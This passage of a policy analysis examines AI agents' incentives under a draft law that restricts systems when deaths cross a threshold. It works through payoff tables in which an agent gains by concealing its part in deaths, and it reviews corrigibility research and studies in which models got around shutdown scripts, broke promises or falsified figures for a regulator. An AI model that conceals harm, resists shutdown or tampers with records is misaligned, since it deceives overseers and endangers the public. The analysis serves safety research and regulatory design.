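Whistleblowers can raise the chance that concealment is detected, which lowers the penalty needed to deter it. If protecting them doubled that chance to 60 percent, a penalty of about $483 million would be enough. The draft does not protect whistleblowers, although the engineers who trace a fault and the lawyers who negotiate a settlement would often know about a concealed death long before any official did. Lawyers' duty of confidentiality might keep them silent even with protection, so engineers would probably matter more.

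Under the draft, the secretary must consider whether a company disclosed a violation voluntarily when setting its fine. This matters more as penalties grow, because a company that has hidden one death and faces a ruinous fine has a strong reason to keep hiding it. A much smaller fine for companies that confess before anyone exposes them would give it a reason to confess. Neither confession nor whistleblowing would help if the AI system had hidden its own part in a death from everyone at the company.

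## What an AI system would want the indicator to show

An AI system that pursues a goal can usually achieve more at full capability than after a restriction, so it has a reason to keep the indicator on the safe side of the threshold. This reason doesn't depend on a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A company protecting its revenue has a similar incentive, but the system may know about the harm before anyone at the company does. Most of the theory describes idealized agents, and it is uncertain how far today's models have goals in this sense.

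### Hiding harm and preventing it

Suppose the agent that sets chlorine doses at waterworks aims only to treat as much water as possible at low cost. A year of normal operation is worth 100 units toward that goal. If a trigger rule fired, it would confine the agent to a few sites, where it could achieve only 20 units a year. The agent expects a 10 percent chance that its own mistakes will kill enough people to fire the rule.

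The agent can lower the chance of a restriction in two ways. It loses 1 unit if it conceals its part in any deaths, which cuts the chance of a trigger to 2 percent. Testing the water more often cuts the chances of the deaths and of the trigger to 4 percent each, but the agent loses 5 units. The last column of the table shows a milder rule, under which the agent could still achieve 90 units.

| Action | Chance of deaths | Chance of a trigger | Expected value, severe rule | Expected value, mild rule |
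|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 92 | 99 |
| Conceal | 10% | 2% | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| Test more | 4% | 4% | 91.8 | 94.6 |

Like a company, the agent gains from an action if the loss it can expect to avoid is larger than the loss the action causes. Under the severe rule, it gains 5.4 units by concealing deaths and loses 0.2 by doing extra testing. Under the mild rule, it does best by doing nothing, so it has no reason to hide deaths or to prevent them.

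Suppose the agent also counts the deaths as a loss of *H* units. If it cannot conceal them, it will test more once *H* exceeds about 3, but if it can, it will test more only once *H* exceeds about 93, nearly the value of a whole year's work.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such reasoning needs stronger assumptions than its users admit. An agent may have several goals, including people's welfare, and a catastrophe that destroyed humanity would frustrate most goals anyway. The first point means that *H* may be large. The second applies less to a rule triggered by ten deaths, because ten deaths would leave most goals unaffected.

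### Compensating a system for its shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It scores outcomes with one utility function if they leave the button alone and with another, which rewards shutting down, if they press it. The paper proves that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept some loss to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If the reward is too high, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed, and might deliberately do harm to persuade them. An outside-signal rule makes the second case worse because the harm itself would trigger the shutdown, without the agent having to persuade anyone.

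Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to look for ways to influence people. They argue that penalizing tampering with the button, an obvious remedy, would not achieve this, because the agent would then look for ways that the programmers' definition of tampering had missed.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to get one. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator unless it was indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the agent receives a compensating bonus if somebody presses the button:

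bonus = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

Here *U_N* is the utility function for normal operation, *U_S* is the one that rewards shutting down, and E is the expected value given the agent's first action. In the waterworks example the bonus is 80 units, so the agent gets 100 whether or not the rule fires. It would get 99 if it hid anything, so it has no reason to.

The scheme has two known failures, the first of which concerns whatever the agent builds. If the agent writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command, because the bonus makes up for anything the agent would lose in a shutdown.

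The second failure is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 units if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 units. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent assumes the coin will land heads and values this plan at 10. In fact, the arm doesn't make heads more likely, and the agent is shut down whenever the coin lands tails.

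With a harm indicator, the trigger rule has the same effect as the arm. Suppose the waterworks agent counts the deaths as a loss of 200 units. Without a rule, extra testing would raise its expected value from 80 to 87, so it would test. Now add a rule that fires whenever the deaths occur, along with the compensating bonus. The agent considers only the cases in which the rule doesn't fire, and nobody has died in those. Doing nothing is then worth 100 and testing is worth 95, so the agent stops testing. The bonus has removed its reason to prevent harm along with its reason to hide it.

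Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem. They expected the machinery problem to be harder, because the method depends on compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

An agent can also pick up a bias from experience, without reasoning about its shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. If half of its trips earn nothing, a trip is worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner would rather it brought in boxes from outside.

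They call a learner safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it ends up acting as though no one will interrupt it again. Some standard methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ is a discount on the future. If a person forces the robot to stop, the estimate still uses the best action it could have taken next. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took, so forced stops lower its estimates. A small change to Sarsa removes the bias. The proofs require people to interrupt by overriding the agent's behavior, and not to interrupt so often early on that it can't explore. The paper also constructs an idealized agent, far too demanding to run on any computer, that learns to act well in a very wide class of environments and is still safely interruptible in a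 weaker sense.

The interruption can be automatic, as in the example of a robot that stops when a system recognizes that it is about to go over a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly, can easily have the property. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind. Orseau and Armstrong also left open the case of an agent that knows about an interruption in advance and should prepare for it, as a hospital's scheduling agent should when an indicator is about to cross a published threshold.

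A safely interruptible learner doesn't learn from interruptions, so they don't teach it to avoid the harm that caused them. The paper assumes that the designer has already written a correct reward function. The waterworks agent's developer must therefore penalize deaths separately in the reward function.

### When uncertainty makes a system accept the switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

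Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 units to the person and a 40 percent chance that it does 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so the robot does better to keep the switch working. If the switch instead stopped the robot at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable it.

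When the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × k

Here *s* measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and *k* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the switch is unrelated to the action's value, *s* is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike. The comparison closely fits grid frequency, since lightning set off the British blackout of 2019. A robot that knew a storm had caused the drop in frequency would learn nothing about its own conduct from the shutdown.

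A more accurate indicator can still give the robot a reason to wait. If it stopped 90 percent of the harmful actions and 10 percent of the good ones, waiting would be worth 5 units and acting at once would be worth 2. But in the game the person decides before the robot acts, whereas a death count rises afterwards, and the robot gains nothing from a stop that comes when the harm is complete.

The robot's incentive to wait also weakens as it becomes more certain, because σ² shrinks. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should ignore the toddler's attempts to switch it off, because the car has better information about where to go. An AI system with far better information than the indicator provides might reason the same way, and might be wrong. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can have new reasons to disable the switch when it and the person each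 see only part of the situation. Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to wait, but would also make it less useful.

### A system that seeks its own shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. People would put barriers in its way and remove them once it had done enough work. They could also lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the button would act as a tripwire for a dangerous ability. Shutdown is also an easier goal to define than human flourishing, and a system that has shut down can't keep gathering resources to make sure it has succeeded.

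An outside-signal rule would give this AI another way to reach its goal. Suppose it expects a 90 percent chance of shutdown from doing its assigned work and a 95 percent chance from a disaster that crosses the threshold. It would prefer the disaster, because it places no value on the victims. A developer could also create this motive by accident. If shutdown were worth 150 units to the waterworks agent instead of 20, the agent would gain from any increase in the chance of a trigger.

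Goldstein and Robinson discuss a similar problem, in which the AI misbehaves so that people will shut it down. One of their replies is a slow shutdown. People would respond to misbehavior by cutting the AI's computing power to a level just short of shutdown, at which it could do nothing to speed up the process. Ordinary work would then be a better way to get shut down. This reply applies well here, because a rule could cut such a system's computing power almost to zero without ever shutting it down.

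They also argue that the design fails safely, because an AI that finds an unintended route to shutdown switches itself off and the designers can try again. That is true if the AI steals a password, but it is little comfort if the AI causes a disaster large enough to trip the rule. They acknowledge a version of this danger in a footnote, where an AI with access to a bomb destroys itself along with much of the population, or an AI that regards its copies as itself tries to destroy the world to eliminate them all.

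The third suggestion is to use shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process, and to release systems with other goals. An outside-signal rule would apply mainly to released systems, so the two ideas would mostly apply to different systems. But the released systems would then lack the tripwire.

### What trained models have done

Thorstad reviews the most thorough test of whether models resist shutdown, by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything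 else lowered its rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three models. As Thorstad argues, unclear instructions may therefore have caused much of the resistance, and none of the tests involved serious harm.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July, tested a different motive, reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what it thinks its automatic grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developer. This motive is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty.

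To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, so that the models would have no examples of model behavior to imitate.

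Each copy then took a programming test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training. The figures show how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
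|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also responded much more strongly in a second test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures for a regulator. On harmless coding style choices, the grader's influence grew over training, while responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed little. Two other models that had learned to cheat on programming tests were more sensitive to the grader than the original models were. The average difference rose from 33 to 86 points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other.

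The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. On December 4, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to influence behavior reliably, and they warn that a null result can reflect a poor setup.

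The study does not show that models try to keep their capabilities. A reward-seeking model might accept a shutdown if it thought the grader approved. The researchers also did not test whether a model would alter a death count or a meter that other people rely on. The falsified reports come closest to an outside indicator. They suggest that a model's honesty about harm can depend on what it expects the grader to reward. An agent like the late version of o3 might report deaths accurately during testing but stop doing so once it concluded that nobody was grading its reports. Højmark and colleagues also review cases in which models interfered with the systems meant to check their work.

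### Secrecy and training

A developer might try to remove the incentive by keeping the rule secret. In the waterworks example, an agent that gave the rule only a 50 percent chance of existing would still gain 2.2 units from concealment. Concealment would stop benefiting the agent only if it put the chance below about 16 percent. A law such as H.R. 9917 is public, and models learn from public text. The July study shows that a model can act on a belief it learned from training documents even when the task instructions don't mention it. A secret threshold would at least prevent a system from aiming just below it. But secrecy would make the rule harder for outsiders to check and leave hospitals unable to prepare for it.

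Keeping the indicator out of training is more promising. Rewarding a model for low death counts would teach it to produce low counts by whatever means worked. Even with the count left out of the reward, a model could still learn to avoid restrictions from ordinary work. Suppose a developer rewards agents for finishing long tasks, and agents that dodge interruptions finish more of them. Training would then favor dodging, although the developer never rewarded it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the general effect in a small simulation, where a trait that had no part in the reward became more common because it tended to accompany actions that did well. Training could not increase the trait if no action displayed it to begin with. Developers would therefore have to look for dodging early in training, as well as leave the indicator out of the reward.

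Neither measure stops a capable agent from working out that a restriction would interfere with its task. An agent with internet access can read the law while it works. Developers can give the agent short tasks, so that it would lose a few hours of work to a restriction instead of a year's. They can also prevent it from altering the measurement. The waterworks agent can't change a coroner's register or a meter on the power grid, but it may write the dosing log that investigators would use to trace the deaths. Copying the log to a public agency would not help if the agent had already written a false entry, so the record would have to come from a separate chlorine sensor that the agent could not adjust or switch off.
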